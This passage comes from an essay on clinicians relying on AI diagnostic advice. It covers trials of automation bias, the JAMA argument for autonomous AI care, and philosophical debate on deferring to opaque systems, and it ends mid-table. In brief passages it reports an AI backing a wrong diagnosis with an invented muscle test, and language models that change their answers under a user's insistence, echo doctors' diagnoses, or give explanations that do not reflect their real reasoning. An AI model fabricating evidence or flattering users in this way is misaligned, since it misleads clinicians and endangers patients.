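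Some trials look better for humans and AI working together. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists read lung samples with and without AI. Of 5,264 readings with AI, 9.1 per cent were right where the unaided reading had been wrong, and only 0.6 per cent were wrong where the unaided reading had been right. This is strong evidence that the AI helped the pathologists, but the comparison doesn't include the AI working alone, so it doesn't show whether the pathologists improved on the AI's readings. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that most studies reported benefits for teams of humans and AI, usually on short-term measures of performance rather than patient outcomes.

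### Can experts tell when the AI is wrong?

The usual argument for a human check is that an expert will notice when the AI is badly wrong. Researchers have tested this by planting mistakes. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one trial in which a 55-year-old woman had drooping eyelids, trouble swallowing and weakness that got worse during the day. Her blood contained antibodies typical of myasthenia gravis, a treatable disease of the connection between nerve and muscle. The AI suggested amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, which is fatal, and supported this with a muscle test that was not in her notes.

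*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues in Pakistan. All 44 doctors had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate an AI's output. Each worked through six cases and could consult ChatGPT or ignore it. About 70 per cent consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Half of the doctors were offered sound advice throughout. For the other half, the researchers put serious errors into the advice on three cases. Doctors offered sound advice scored 84.9 per cent and those offered flawed advice scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points.

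Part of the 14-point difference may be help that the second group didn't get, rather than harm, because no group worked without AI. In a 2023 study led by Sarah Jabbour, 457 American clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure and were right 73.0 per cent of the time without AI. A normal AI model raised this by 2.9 points, and a model with a built-in bias lowered it by 11.3, according to McKnight's Senior Living. Showing clinicians which parts of the X-ray the biased model had used recovered only about two of the lost points, a gain that chance could explain.

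Even long experience only partly protects radiologists from wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to win their trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 45.5 per cent when it was wrong. Inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent.

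All these researchers planted far more errors than a good system would make, because an experiment with one mistake in 100 cases would need a great many doctors. This limits what we can conclude from their results. A doctor who gets wrong advice in half of her cases is more likely to become suspicious than one who gets it once a month. On the other hand, researchers choose errors that can do damage, and a real system's mistakes might be easier or harder to spot.

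Doctors can also fail to notice that an AI is wrong even when the results of their own treatment show it. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, ran two experiments with 223 doctors in all. Each doctor was shown 60 fictitious patients with a made-up disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half barely sensitive. The doctor decided whether to give each patient the drug and saw at once whether the patient recovered. The labels did not predict how well the drug worked. In the first experiment, 70 per cent of treated and 20 per cent of untreated patients recovered, whatever their label.

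The doctors gave the drug to 89 per cent of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56 per cent of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, when the correct rating for both was 50. In the second experiment, 70 per cent of patients recovered with or without the drug, so the correct rating was zero, but the doctors rated it 67.6 for the "highly sensitive" group and 47.2 for the others.

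By following the AI's labels, the doctors made it harder to find out that the labels were wrong. In the second experiment, the typical doctor left only six or seven of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, so she rarely saw that such patients got better by themselves. A hospital that routinely follows its software has the same problem, because it seldom sees what would have happened if it had not. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that relying on the labels may have been sensible, since the doctors knew nothing about the disease and had no information on whether anyone had tested the AI. But that would excuse the doctors' early decisions better than their final ratings, which they gave after 60 patients.

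### Too much trust and too little

Doctors often fail to follow good advice, even though they accept bad advice so readily. Medical Economics reports that about 75 per cent of studies on algorithm aversion have found it, and that it is strongest among highly trained experts, including doctors. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays, in which the AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of them on one common measure. The AI's help did not improve their performance on average, because they gave its output too little weight. The Kenyan clinical officers also seldom fully followed even the most serious alerts.

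The same group can show both automation bias and algorithm aversion. The doctors in the skin-disease study stuck with their own wrong answers in 36 per cent of the cases where CORA could have corrected them, and gave up right answers in 35 per cent of the cases where it was mistaken. Urging them to trust the software more would probably have reduced the first figure and raised the second. To reduce both, they would have needed to get better at telling good advice from bad.

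The doctors relied heavily on the sources that CORA displayed, and this helped them only when CORA was right. When a doctor thought that at least one extract supported CORA's answer, she adopted a correct answer 77 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent when she thought none did. But when she was right and CORA was wrong, she kept her own answer only 35 per cent of the time if she thought an extract supported CORA, compared with 92 per cent if she thought none did. The last two figures come from just 48 decisions. An extract about the right disease can look like support without settling the question, and Chanda and colleagues think this misled the doctors.

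A better warning would depend on whether the AI is likely to be right in the particular case. A second trial in the same series, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested this with 72 doctors, again with errors in half of the advice. One group saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light that combined ratings from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the group without the warnings, but its doctors were, in effect, deferring to other AI models about when to distrust ChatGPT.

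Doctors have a stronger reason to overrule the AI when they know something it doesn't. Hart, the nurse, had seen the dialysis catheter, though he did not claim to be better than the alert at recognising sepsis. In most of the trials above, the doctor and the AI read the same text, so the trials could not measure how often a doctor at the bedside has extra information, and they probably understate the value of a human check. Still, the experiments by Vinas and colleagues are a reason not to expect too much from such a check, because the doctors in them had extra information, in the form of 60 results, and mostly failed to use it.

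People may also lose their ability to check the AI. Researchers have documented deskilling among endoscopists, the doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, after they worked with AI that assists in colonoscopy, according to Medical Economics. In the earlier example, if the doctor's own accuracy fell from 85 to 75 per cent, the AI would be right in 86 per cent of their disagreements, up from 77. Deferring would then be more reasonable, partly because people had been deferring, and the doctor would be less useful if the software failed.

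### The argument that oversight will make care worse

In August 2026 the medical journal JAMA published an opinion article that drew a radical conclusion from findings like these. *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* is by Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, with Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla. They argue as follows:

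1. AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at five mental tasks: gathering information from patients, diagnosing, choosing tests, prescribing treatment in line with guidelines and managing chronic disease.
2. The gap will probably widen, because AI is improving quickly while doctors who rely on it lose skill.
3. When AI alone is consistently better than humans alone, it is also better than the two together.
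4. Keeping doctors in or on the loop to correct the AI's mistakes is therefore likely to make care worse.

They expect AI to be ready to do such work by itself in "some, maybe many" areas of care by 2030. In Southwick's interview *Ezekiel Emanuel* (2026), Emanuel explained the fourth step using the example of an AI that is right 99.9 per cent of the time. He said that the better the AI is, the more likely a doctor's correction is to be wrong.

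Three of the four authors have financial ties to the industry. Vinod Khosla is a venture capitalist and early investor in OpenAI. He has also invested in Curai Health, which provides primary care with AI, and his son Neal Khosla is its chief executive. Curai would benefit directly if regulators stopped requiring a human in the loop. The Medical Republic's angry reply, *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI*, points out that Emanuel is a venture partner at Oak HC/FT, an investment firm with health care holdings. These interests are a good reason to check the article's claims against independent evidence. The pooled experiments provide such evidence for the third step, since they came from MIT researchers who had no part in the article.

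Emanuel's arithmetic is right for an AI that makes one mistake in 1,000 cases, but published medical tests show far higher error rates on difficult cases. MIRA got about 12 per cent of its simulated emergencies wrong. Even if newer models make half as many mistakes, a doctor would have about 60 per 1,000 cases to find. She may be bad at finding them, as the skin-disease doctors were, but that would depend on her skill, the information she has and the design of the software, any of which could change.

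The third step also holds better as a summary of averages than as a general law. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI was clearly better than unaided doctors, and doctors who worked with it did about as well as it did. This doesn't support the idea that a doctor's final say must do harm, but it doesn't show that her say was worth having either. Having the final say would take her between a few minutes and an hour per patient, and a hospital might reasonably ask what it gains from that time.

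Several critics challenged the evidence for the first step. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, objected that some of the studies were only simulations and that some contradicted the article's conclusion. He also cited a February 2026 paper in Nature, which found that most patients had trouble getting the medical advice they needed from a chatbot. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *《美国医学会杂志》一论文称AI已超越人类医生，引发行业反对* (2026) relays these remarks from Wired. As the Nature finding suggests, an AI without a doctor still depends on the patient to describe the problem well enough and act on the answer, so removing the doctor may prevent the doctor's mistakes but not the patient's.

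Commenting on the article, Eric Topol said the claim "remains unproven" because the studies were not of real medical practice. The authors largely accept this. They told Southwick that only a few of the studies took place in real clinics, and they blame rules on liability, regulation and payment for making such studies difficult. One exception among their examples is a 2023 randomised trial in which people with type 2 diabetes used a voice-based AI to adjust their insulin. They reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. Insulin dosing suits such a system unusually well, because a blood sugar reading soon shows whether the last change was right.

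Sumant Ranji, a hospital doctor who works on quality improvement, objects more generally in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* that better scores on measurable steps often fail to produce better health, as medicine has learned over decades. His example is the Kenyan trial, in which AI improved the notes but had no clear effect on treatment failure. He is right that this gap undermines confidence in AI-only care, but it equally undermines confidence in hybrids, which rest on the same kind of evidence. Nobody has shown that adding a doctor's veto to a good AI improves patients' health.

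Other replies accept much of the case on diagnosis but deny that diagnosis is most of a doctor's job. "But medicine is not a collection of tasks," Whyte wrote, as The Medical Republic reports. Robert Wachter, a physician whose book the JAMA article criticises, agrees that AI will learn to make sense of a messy real case, which many doctors had expected to remain a human skill. But he argues in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026) that the article neglects what else doctors bring to a consultation and how much patients will continue to value it. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers on the Boston emergency study, and Andrew Parsons argue that however accurate AI becomes, a human must weigh the patient's circumstances, accept the risk of a treatment and answer for the result. UVA Research News summarises their position in the title of *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore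 to AI* (2026).

These replies and the JAMA article are partly about different decisions. A veto by a less accurate doctor tends to do harm when the question is whether Dr Parker's patient has a clot, but greater accuracy does not settle whether the patient should risk a haemorrhage. This is a stronger reason to protect the patient's choice than the doctor's. If Dr Parker overrides the AI because she misjudges how likely a haemorrhage is, she is making a factual mistake, and it is no less harmful to him if she calls it clinical judgement.

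### What chess shows

Chess is the standard example of a field in which human help stopped improving the computer's results. The program Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. According to Medical Economics, an unaided human last beat an unaided computer in 2005. By 2017, computers alone had overtaken even the best teams of humans and computers.

These dates are evidence against the assumption that a human and a machine together always beat the machine alone. Medical informatics has had much the same assumption as a "fundamental theorem", and *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), a comment in a BMJ journal, notes that recent results contradict it. In chess, the human partners could stop helping without getting any worse themselves. As the programs improved, fewer of their moves were mistakes, so a player who changed a move was more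 and more likely to be spoiling a good one.

The dates also fit poorly with the third step of the JAMA argument. For some years after computers could beat any unaided human, the best human-computer teams were still stronger than computers alone. A weaker partner can evidently help a stronger one, at least for a while, if he is good at choosing when to intervene. We can't tell from chess how long such a period would last in medicine, or whether it has already ended for some tasks.

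In chess, the program and its human partner have the same information about the board, and everyone agrees on what counts as winning. A lost game harms nobody, so players could test human-program teams against programs alone thousands of times. The closest equivalent in medicine is a written case with a known diagnosis, and AI has done best on these. At the bedside, the doctor may have information that the software doesn't, and patients differ about what counts as a good outcome.

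Chess players let the programs play without human help and learned that the help had become useless. Finding out whether the same is true of doctors would take a trial like the one Topol proposes, in which AI manages some patients by itself.

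## Does a better track record create a duty to defer?

Until somebody runs such a trial, a doctor whose AI is more accurate than she is has to decide how much its record should influence her beliefs. Some philosophers argue that when a source is more reliable than you, you should drop your own reasons and adopt its answer. That is good advice for a novice facing an expert, but a doctor's own judgement is usually right too, and she may know things about the patient that nobody entered into the software.

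### The track-record argument

The argument comes from political philosophy. Joseph Raz asked what could give one person authority over another's actions. His test, roughly, was whether you would do better at acting on the reasons you already have if you followed the other person's directions than if you tried to work out for yourself what to do. The philosopher Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, applies a similar test to belief, partly to defend the teaching authority of the Catholic Church. The argument goes like this:

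1. You have good grounds to think that a source is more likely than you to be right about some subject.
2. If you adopt all of its answers on that subject, you will be right as often as it is.
3. If you weigh its answers against your own reasons, you will sometimes go your own way.
4. When you do, you will be wrong more often than right, so your record will be worse than the source's.
5. You want true beliefs, so you should let its answer replace your own reasons.

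In the earlier example, an AI is right 95 per cent of the time, a doctor is right 85 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. If the doctor always adopts the AI's answer, she too will be right 95 per cent of the time. If she keeps her own answer in a randomly chosen fifth of their disagreements, her accuracy falls to 93 per cent, and if she keeps it in a random half, to 90 per cent.

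The conclusion is called the preemption thesis. In Zagzebski's words, an authority's belief gives me a reason that "replaces my other reasons relevant to believing p", where p is any claim within the authority's field. This is stronger than advice to give experts a lot of weight, because it gives my own evidence no weight, whichever side it favours. If I only gave the expert a lot of weight, I could still disagree when I had enough evidence of my own. Zagzebski's 2012 book, *Epistemic Authority*, adds that the reason doesn't depend on what the authority says, so if it had said the opposite, I would have had reason to believe the opposite.

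Zagzebski avoids the word "duty" and writes about what a rational, self-governing person should believe. Arnon Keren, who also accepts preemption, is willing to call it a duty. But in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief* (2014) he denies that Raz's justification carries over from action to belief. An investor must either sell a share or keep it, whereas a believer can also suspend judgement. Zagzebski replies that an authority can suspend judgement too, and that we should follow it when it does. This works only if the source reports when the evidence is inconclusive. A program that must either flag a scan or pass it can't do that, so a doctor who always adopts its answer can't suspend judgement, as she could when following a careful colleague.

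The fourth step is the weakest. It holds for someone who departs from the AI at random or with poor judgement, but not for someone who weighs the evidence correctly. In the example, a doctor who weighs it correctly will always give the same yes-or-no answer as the AI, because the AI is more reliable than she is. If she preempts, she will be 95 per cent confident in that answer in every case. If she also counts her own judgement, she will be 99 per cent confident when it agrees with the AI's answer and 77 per cent confident when it doesn't, which is how often the AI is right in each group. The lower figure can change what she does, since a 23 per cent chance of a mistake may well justify another test.

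On the total evidence view, the doctor should count both judgements in this way. Doing so matters less as the gap in skill grows. If the doctor's own answers were no better than a coin toss, both figures would be 95 per cent, and she would lose nothing by ignoring her own opinion.

### Does the source already have your evidence?

Grundmann, in *Preemptive Authority*, defends preemption in another way, using the example of a pupil called Sara. She learns that Einstein denied that any two events must either be simultaneous or not. Her everyday experience suggests he was wrong, but Einstein had the same experience and took it into account. If Sara adds hers to his verdict, she counts it twice, and her confidence ends up different from his, though she has every reason to think his is right.

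On Grundmann's account, the expert's verdict works like the news that a red lamp is shining on some objects. Once you know about the lamp, their red appearance is no longer evidence that they are red, however vivid the colour. Similarly, Sara can still feel that Einstein must be wrong, but she can't use that feeling as a reason.

Grundmann adds that the argument fails if the novice has reason to think that she has relevant evidence the expert lacks, that the expert is relying on reasons from outside the field, or that the evidence allows more than one reasonable answer. He considers such cases unusual, as they are between a pupil and Einstein, but they are common when a doctor is treating a patient. The doctor has examined the patient, while the AI may have had only the notes. Advice such as the blood thinners for Dr Parker's patient also goes beyond medical fact.

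Hexsel, in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, defends a still narrower version, which applies only when a layperson faces someone with far more knowledge and skill. He limits it to these cases because it is hard to imagine how the layperson could then know that the expert is wrong. A dermatologist is not a layperson about skin, so this version doesn't apply to her even if the software is better than she is, though it might apply to her patient.

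### Can an AI be an authority?

Some definitions require an authority to have beliefs and be able to give reasons for them, which would probably rule out most software. Others require only that the authority be in a better position to get the right answer. Lange argues that some AI systems meet the second kind of definition, and he counts this as a reason to reject the first. Zagzebski had already accepted that a satellite navigation system can be an authority for a driver, although she thinks obeying a person also involves a kind of trust that obeying a device does not.

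Lack and colleagues are more cautious. They class calculators, clocks and maps as tools that we trust because of their design and calibration. They would grant authority to a language model only for a limited task, and only if its user understands what it can and cannot do. Pozzi and colleagues would rather drop the notion of AI authority. The definition they discuss treats an authority's word as a reason to disregard other evidence, and they think a doctor usually needs to consider an AI's output alongside other evidence.

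Whether we call an AI an "authority" matters little when deciding whether to believe it. A nurse accepts a thermometer's reading over her own guess from the patient's forehead, even though the thermometer has no beliefs. Her choice should depend on whether the device is more reliable than she is in this kind of case. The word is misleading if it suggests a right to be obeyed, because accuracy alone doesn't confer one.

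### How opacity sharpens the objections

Philosophers had raised three main objections to preemption before anyone applied it to AI. Lange thinks each applies more strongly to an opaque system than to a human expert.

Experts can overlook things that a novice knows. Defenders of preemption such as Grundmann reply that an expert's verdict replaces only the reasons the expert has taken into account. A novice can often find out which reasons a human expert considered. Hart, the nurse with the sepsis alert, could ask a doctor whether she had noticed the dialysis catheter, but he couldn't ask the alert. Lange fears that users who know an AI's excellent record will assume it has already taken into account whatever they know. The experiments only partly support this psychological claim, since doctors also reject good advice.

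Deference can also protect a bad authority. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey notes that people raised to trust a corrupt community's leaders may doubt them, but under preemption they apparently have to set those doubts aside. She also gives the example of a gynaecologist who abused thousands of patients over 30 years and used his expertise as cover. If he told a patient that what he was doing was standard practice, would she have to believe him? Hexsel answers that preemption applies only to what an expert really believes, and that a patient whose doctor is already behaving improperly has good reason to think he is lying.

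Defenders of deference disagree about what can count against an expert. Zagzebski thinks that if your doctor tells you to take 4,000 pills an hour, the advice is outrageous enough for you to stop treating him as an authority. Grundmann objects that this relies on your own reasons about medicine, which you were supposed to have set aside. He would require grounds from outside medicine, such as evidence that the doctor is joking or has taken a bribe. His version is more consistent, but it would make a patient slower to reject dangerous advice.

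Lange argues that a bad AI is harder to detect than a bad expert because it shows no hesitation or self-doubt and its errors of logic are hidden. This is less true of language models, which can express doubt and sometimes contradict themselves. Software is also easier to test in one respect, because a hospital can run it on thousands of old cases with known results, which would be impractical with a doctor. The greater danger is that people who follow a system stop producing the evidence that would reveal its errors, as happened with the invented drug labels in the previous section.

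The last objection is that preemption separates a belief from the reasons for it. In *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015), Christoph Jäger argues that this is especially awkward when the person and the authority already agree. A doctor with sound evidence of pneumonia would have to stop relying on it and believe the diagnosis only because the AI had given it too. Grundmann can reply that the doctor still has her reasons and merely can't use them for now. But a human expert can usually offer his own reasons to replace them, and Lange points out that an opaque system offers none.

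A doctor who defers to the software may be no less accurate at first, even if she no longer has her own reasons for the diagnosis. But those reasons could matter if the patient gets worse, because a doctor who knows why she suspected pneumonia knows which new findings should change her mind. If she knows only the software's answer, she has to run the software again.

### Lange's alternative

Lange proposes that a user should defer by default to a system that has shown itself more reliable, and should withhold or reconsider her deference in any of four conditions:

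- **Domain mismatch.** The case lies outside the area in which somebody has validated the system, as when software tested on adults reads a child's scan.
- **Signs of unreliability.** There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same error.
- **Conflicting authority.** A comparably reliable human or AI disagrees.
- **New evidence.** The user has reasons of her own that the system plausibly did not take into account.

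In practice, his view is close to Grundmann's limited preemption, though he presents it as a total evidence view. If none of the conditions holds, the user defers, and her own opinion makes no difference to her conclusion. The fourth condition is nearly the same as Grundmann's first limit. The two camps still disagree about how confident she should be, but they would mostly tell her to do the same things.

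Lange claims that his rule would help experts keep their skills, because they have to look out for the four conditions, and that it would provide a reason for human control that doesn't depend on moral or political values. The claim about skills is doubtful, because checking whether a scan falls within the validated range is a different skill from reading it. A doctor could keep doing these checks for years while losing the ability to read scans.

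A doctor on a ward can't check all four conditions herself. She sees too few cases to notice a bias that affects one patient in 200, and she may not know which hospitals the developer's test scans came from. The hospital or the supplier has to collect this information and show it to her. Lange accepts that his standard is demanding and that few current systems meet it. He thinks narrow imaging software comes closest, provided it has been through rigorous clinical trials and lets doctors question odd results.

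Only she can check the fourth condition, which is also the vaguest. If a system is opaque, it could plausibly have failed to account for almost any factor.

### Broken legs

The psychologist Paul Meehl described this problem in 1954, using the example of a formula that gives a 90 per cent chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. Someone who learns that the professor has just broken his leg should ignore the formula.

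Meehl did not conclude that experts should often override formulas. By then about 20 studies had compared statistical predictions with clinicians' judgement. After a correction to one study, the statistical predictions did at least as well as the clinicians in all of them, even though the clinicians in several had extra information. By 1989 Meehl and two colleagues had concluded that clinicians who are free to override a formula find too many exceptions, so they make more wrong changes than right ones.

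Real exceptions are rare, so even a doctor who is good at spotting them can make mostly false ones. Suppose that 10 patients in 1,000 have a feature that should overturn the AI's answer, and that a doctor notices it in nine of them. If she also mistakes an ordinary detail for such a feature in 5 per cent of the other 990 patients, she will make about 50 false exceptions, and only about 15 per cent of all her exceptions will be real.

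She may feel that statistics about other people can't apply to her patient. Gordon Allport, another psychologist, argued in 1942 that if 80 per cent of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it doesn't follow that a particular one has an 80 per cent chance of doing so, because the causes in his own life will determine whether he does. That may be true, but it doesn't help anyone who has to make a prediction without knowing those causes.

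The broken leg is a good reason to ignore the formula because anyone can verify it, its effect on cinema-going is hardly in doubt, and the formula did not include it. Hart's catheter was similar in all three respects. A doctor's feeling that a patient "looks wrong" is harder to classify. Pozzi and colleagues report that Bjerring and Busch allow that this kind of know-how may excuse a doctor who departs from a superior AI, but leave her to justify it. Pozzi and colleagues object that this ranks the doctor's know-how below the software from the start. A hospital could test such feelings by asking doctors to record them before seeing the AI's answer and then checking how often they were right.

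Opacity only partly prevents a doctor from using the fourth condition. She can't see how an opaque system weighs its inputs, but the hospital can still show her what the inputs were. If the catheter was not among them, she has a reason that the system could not have used, but if it was, she can't tell whether it affected the advice.

Lange suggests giving the AI the extra fact and asking for an updated assessment, which is a useful test but easy for a doctor to misuse. Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, warn that a doctor who keeps adjusting a system until its answer looks sensible will only confirm what she already thought. With a language model, she should also leave out her own conclusion when she enters the fact, because the model in the trial by Everett and colleagues tended to repeat the doctors' diagnoses once it had them. If the answer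 stays the same after she has entered the fact once, her claim to have relevant information that the AI lacks is much weaker, and she should again give the AI's track record heavy weight.

### Disagreeing with something that can't argue

Philosophers call two people peers on a question if they have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. On one common view, peers who find that they disagree should each become less confident. In a 2020 paper that Pozzi and colleagues discuss, Grote and Berens imagined a dermatologist and an algorithm that classify the same patch of skin differently but with similar confidence. They found it hard to say how much weight she should give the algorithm without knowing how it reached its answer. But they thought deferring would be reasonable, because the algorithm had probably learned from several experts' opinions.

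If so, the dermatologist is roughly in the position of a doctor outvoted by a panel of colleagues. She has good reason to doubt herself, but the panel may share a blind spot. Software trained on experts' opinions rather than biopsy results will tend to repeat the errors that most experts make. A test that also treats experts' opinions as the right answers would not reveal those errors.

Kempt and Nagel argue that a doctor who disagrees with a diagnostic system is not disagreeing with a peer. Two doctors can exchange reasons until one convinces the other or both see that they need more evidence. A diagnostic system, they argue, neither gives reasons in this sense nor responds to them. The doctor in charge therefore has to justify her decision either way, without being able to confirm the system's answer or explain why it is wrong.

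They compare her with a doctor whose trusted colleague gives a conflicting diagnosis and dies before the two can discuss it. They would not allow this doctor simply to adopt his diagnosis, because he can no longer take responsibility for it. The worry about responsibility is sensible, but it doesn't affect what she should believe. If the colleague was usually right, his last opinion is as good a guide to the patient's illness as it was when he was alive.

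Their solution is a "rule of disagreement". If the AI confirms the doctor's diagnosis, she goes ahead, and if it contradicts her, she must ask a second doctor. Pozzi and colleagues object that there may be no time for this when the patient has a clot in the lung, and that the second doctor may propose a third treatment. They also point out that the rule treats agreement as safe, although the doctor and the AI may both be wrong.

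The value of the rule depends on whether the AI and the doctors make the same mistakes. Suppose the second doctor is also right 85 per cent of the time and the hospital adopts whichever answer gets two votes out of three. If all the mistakes are independent, the final answer is right 96.5 per cent of the time, which is better than the AI alone. When both doctors reject the AI's answer, they are right 63 per cent of the time, although each is less reliable than the AI. This is a problem for the track-record argument, which compares the best source only with one person's own judgement, and for Lange's third condition, which covers only a source of comparable reliability.

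Suppose, as in the earlier variation, that 30 of the AI's 50 mistakes per 1,000 cases fall on cases that the first doctor also gets wrong. The second doctor would then review 140 disputed cases. Even if she got 85 per cent of them right, the final accuracy would be 94.9 per cent, slightly worse than the AI alone. She would never see the 30 shared mistakes, because the rule sends her only disagreements.

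### Systems that state their reasons

Kempt and Nagel wrote before chatbots were in wide use. A doctor can now ask a language model why it suggested a diagnosis, object, and get a reply. This looks much more like an argument between colleagues. If the model changes its answer because her objection is good, their main reason for denying that she can disagree with it as a peer no longer holds. But it is hard to be sure that this is why it changed, since a model may also change its answer because she insisted.

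Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which is called chain of thought. Lack and colleagues acknowledge that these steps can make the answers more accurate, since the model uses the text it has already written to produce the rest. But as already mentioned, the steps may not reflect the real process. Users may also not see them, because some products show only a summary written by a smaller model, or a label such as "evaluating". Lack and colleagues also cite evidence that giving an explanation can increase trust even when its content is random.

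So a model's stated reasons are of limited use for Lange's fourth condition. Its explanation may include the catheter when the catheter did not affect the answer, or omit it when it did. Comparing the model's answers to the case with and without the catheter gives better evidence of whether it had an effect.

Lack and colleagues conclude that people should actively discourage asking models to give users their reasons. This goes too far, at least for doctors with access to the patient's records, because they can check a stated reason even if it played no part in producing the answer. When the AI wrongly diagnosed amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, it cited a muscle test that had never been done, and a doctor would have discovered this by checking the notes.

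## May a doctor follow advice that she cannot explain to the patient?

A doctor can have good reason to believe an opaque AI system and still have little to say when the patient asks why. She can usually rely on its forecasts if she can tell him how accurate they have been for similar people. But she can't let the system choose which risks he should take, and many recommendations include such a choice without stating it.

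### Two duties that can conflict

Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, hold that a doctor's epistemic duty to follow a superior AI applies only "everything being equal", so other considerations can outweigh it. They also assume that many of the best systems will be black boxes, meaning that not even their engineers can explain why a given input leads to a given output.

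The conflicting duty comes from patient-centred medicine, which requires a doctor to treat the patient as a person with his own values and to make him a partner in the decision by giving him information he can understand and reason with. Bjerring and Busch see no obvious conflict between black-box AI and the first requirement, since doctor and patient can still discuss what he wants and turn down the AI's suggestion. The second requirement is harder to meet because the doctor can't give the patient reasons she doesn't have.

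Their example is a patient called Mary. A network trained on the records of millions of patients puts her risk of an aggressive breast cancer at 92 per cent. The network is more accurate than any specialist, but it combines hundreds of variables in a way nobody can interpret. When Mary asks why her risk is so high, the doctor can only reply that the network is usually right. In a second version, the network ranks the removal of both breasts far above the hormone treatment that Mary would prefer. The doctor can describe the side effects of each, but she can't explain why the hormones would probably fail. Bjerring and Busch conclude that Mary can't make an informed decision, so the doctor must fail in one duty or the other, but they don't say which duty should take priority.

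The second version is stronger because the missing reason could change what Mary should do. If hormone treatment tends to fail in women like her because they stop taking the tablets, she could resolve to keep taking them, but that resolve won't help if the cause is something in the tumour.

Bjerring and Busch also write that a doctor who expects her patient to distrust a black box may be tempted to recommend a treatment that she thinks is worse but that he is more likely to accept.

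### Is tested reliability enough?

The philosopher Alex John London, whom Bjerring and Busch quote, argued in 2019 that medicine often works without explanations. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. For decades they have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods, and researchers still aren't sure why it helps. London thinks that careful testing matters more than explanation, partly because plausible explanations have misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, for example, on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return. Trials eventually showed that the theory was false.

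Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, also defend reliability, arguing that doctors are justified in believing a system's results if it has passed tests against known answers, has a record of successful use and has stood up to expert scrutiny. Doctors already take responsibility for using MRI scanners whose workings they can't fully explain. Durán and Jongsma also doubt that a second program, built to show which variables influenced the first, would solve the problem. The second program is opaque too, so the doctor would need a separate reason to believe what it shows.

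Bjerring and Busch reply that a doctor can tell the patient more about a drug whose mechanism is unexplained than about a black box's advice. She can say who took part in the trials, how the researchers tested the drug and how large the effect was. They argue that such basic information may not be available for a black box. Its answer might depend on a mix of variables such as coffee consumption, hair colour and holidays in Italy.

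They may be right about the jumble, but the doctor can still describe how well the system has performed. Suppose a hospital had tested Mary's network on 10,000 women and it had given 200 of them a risk of about 92 per cent. If about 184 of those 200 went on to develop the cancer, the doctor could tell Mary that, and how many of the women were her age. This wouldn't explain why Mary is at risk, but a lithium trial doesn't explain why the drug will help a particular patient either.

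Lithium still has two advantages over unexplained AI advice. A doctor who prescribes it knows that she chose it because this patient has the illness that the trials studied. An AI's reasons may also differ from one patient to the next, so if his record contains someone else's test result, she may not notice that the advice depends on it.

The more important advantage is that lithium's trials tested whether the drug makes patients better. Researchers assigned it at random, so they could attribute the difference in results to the drug. Validation studies of AI usually show only how well a system predicts what happened to past patients under the care they received. One network rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than the general population. The prediction was accurate, but only because hospitals typically sent such patients straight to intensive care. A doctor who sent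 such a patient home because of the low figure could have killed him.

So past records can justify relying on a diagnosis or a forecast, but advice about treatment needs evidence more like lithium's. A hospital could get that evidence from a trial in which only some clinicians, chosen at random, receive the AI's advice. The Kenyan trial used this design and found no clear benefit to patients. Hospitals may have to do much of the checking themselves. Epocrates reports that a September 2026 position paper from the American College of Physicians called local governance essential because federal review of AI devices is still quite limited.

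Some philosophers defend explanation on practical grounds. Critics have called it "lethal prejudice" to give up accuracy for explanation. In *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard reply that clinicians may prefer a system they can interpret to a more accurate black box. An accurate system does patients little good if their doctors ignore it. This is a sensible reason to build interpretable systems for now, but it would lose force if doctors learned to trust well-tested opaque ones.

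### Separating the forecast from the choice

Durán and Jongsma agree that an algorithm's reliability doesn't determine what a doctor should do. They describe an algorithm that detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both groups could accept the algorithm's result and say that they were putting safety first.

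The same problem arises when an AI recommends a treatment outright. Take an invented patient, a 79-year-old man with a tumour that surgeons could remove. An AI makes these forecasts:

| | Surgery | No surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Average survival | 30 months | 24 months |
| Chance that he loses his independence | 40% | 10% |

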